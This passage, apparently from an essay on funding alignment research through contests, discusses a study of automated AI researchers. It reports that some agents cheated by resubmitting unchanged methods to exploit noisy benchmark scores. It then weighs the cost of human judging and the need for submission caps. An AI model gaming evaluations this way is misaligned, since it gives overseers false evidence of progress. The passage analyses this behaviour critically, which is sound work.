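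Some agents also exploited noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. In a contest that allowed resubmission, a team could keep entering the same work until the judges erred in its favour, instead of doing research.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. But people chose the benchmarks, and the results with a single benchmark show how much that choice matters. For a problem without a good benchmark, a person still has to judge the entries. If that takes four hours at $150 an hour, judging a method costs $600, about a hundred times the cost of the agent that produced it. The sponsor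 is then limited by how many entries it can judge well, so a contest open to automated entries needs a cap on submissions.

Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. They also expect some serious failures to appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so researchers may need many long runs just to observe them. Each attempt to fix such a failure would be expensive, even if an AI agent came up with the idea at no cost. A foundation working on those problems could again fund only a few attempts per team, and the 16-against-8 calculation would apply much as it does to human teams.
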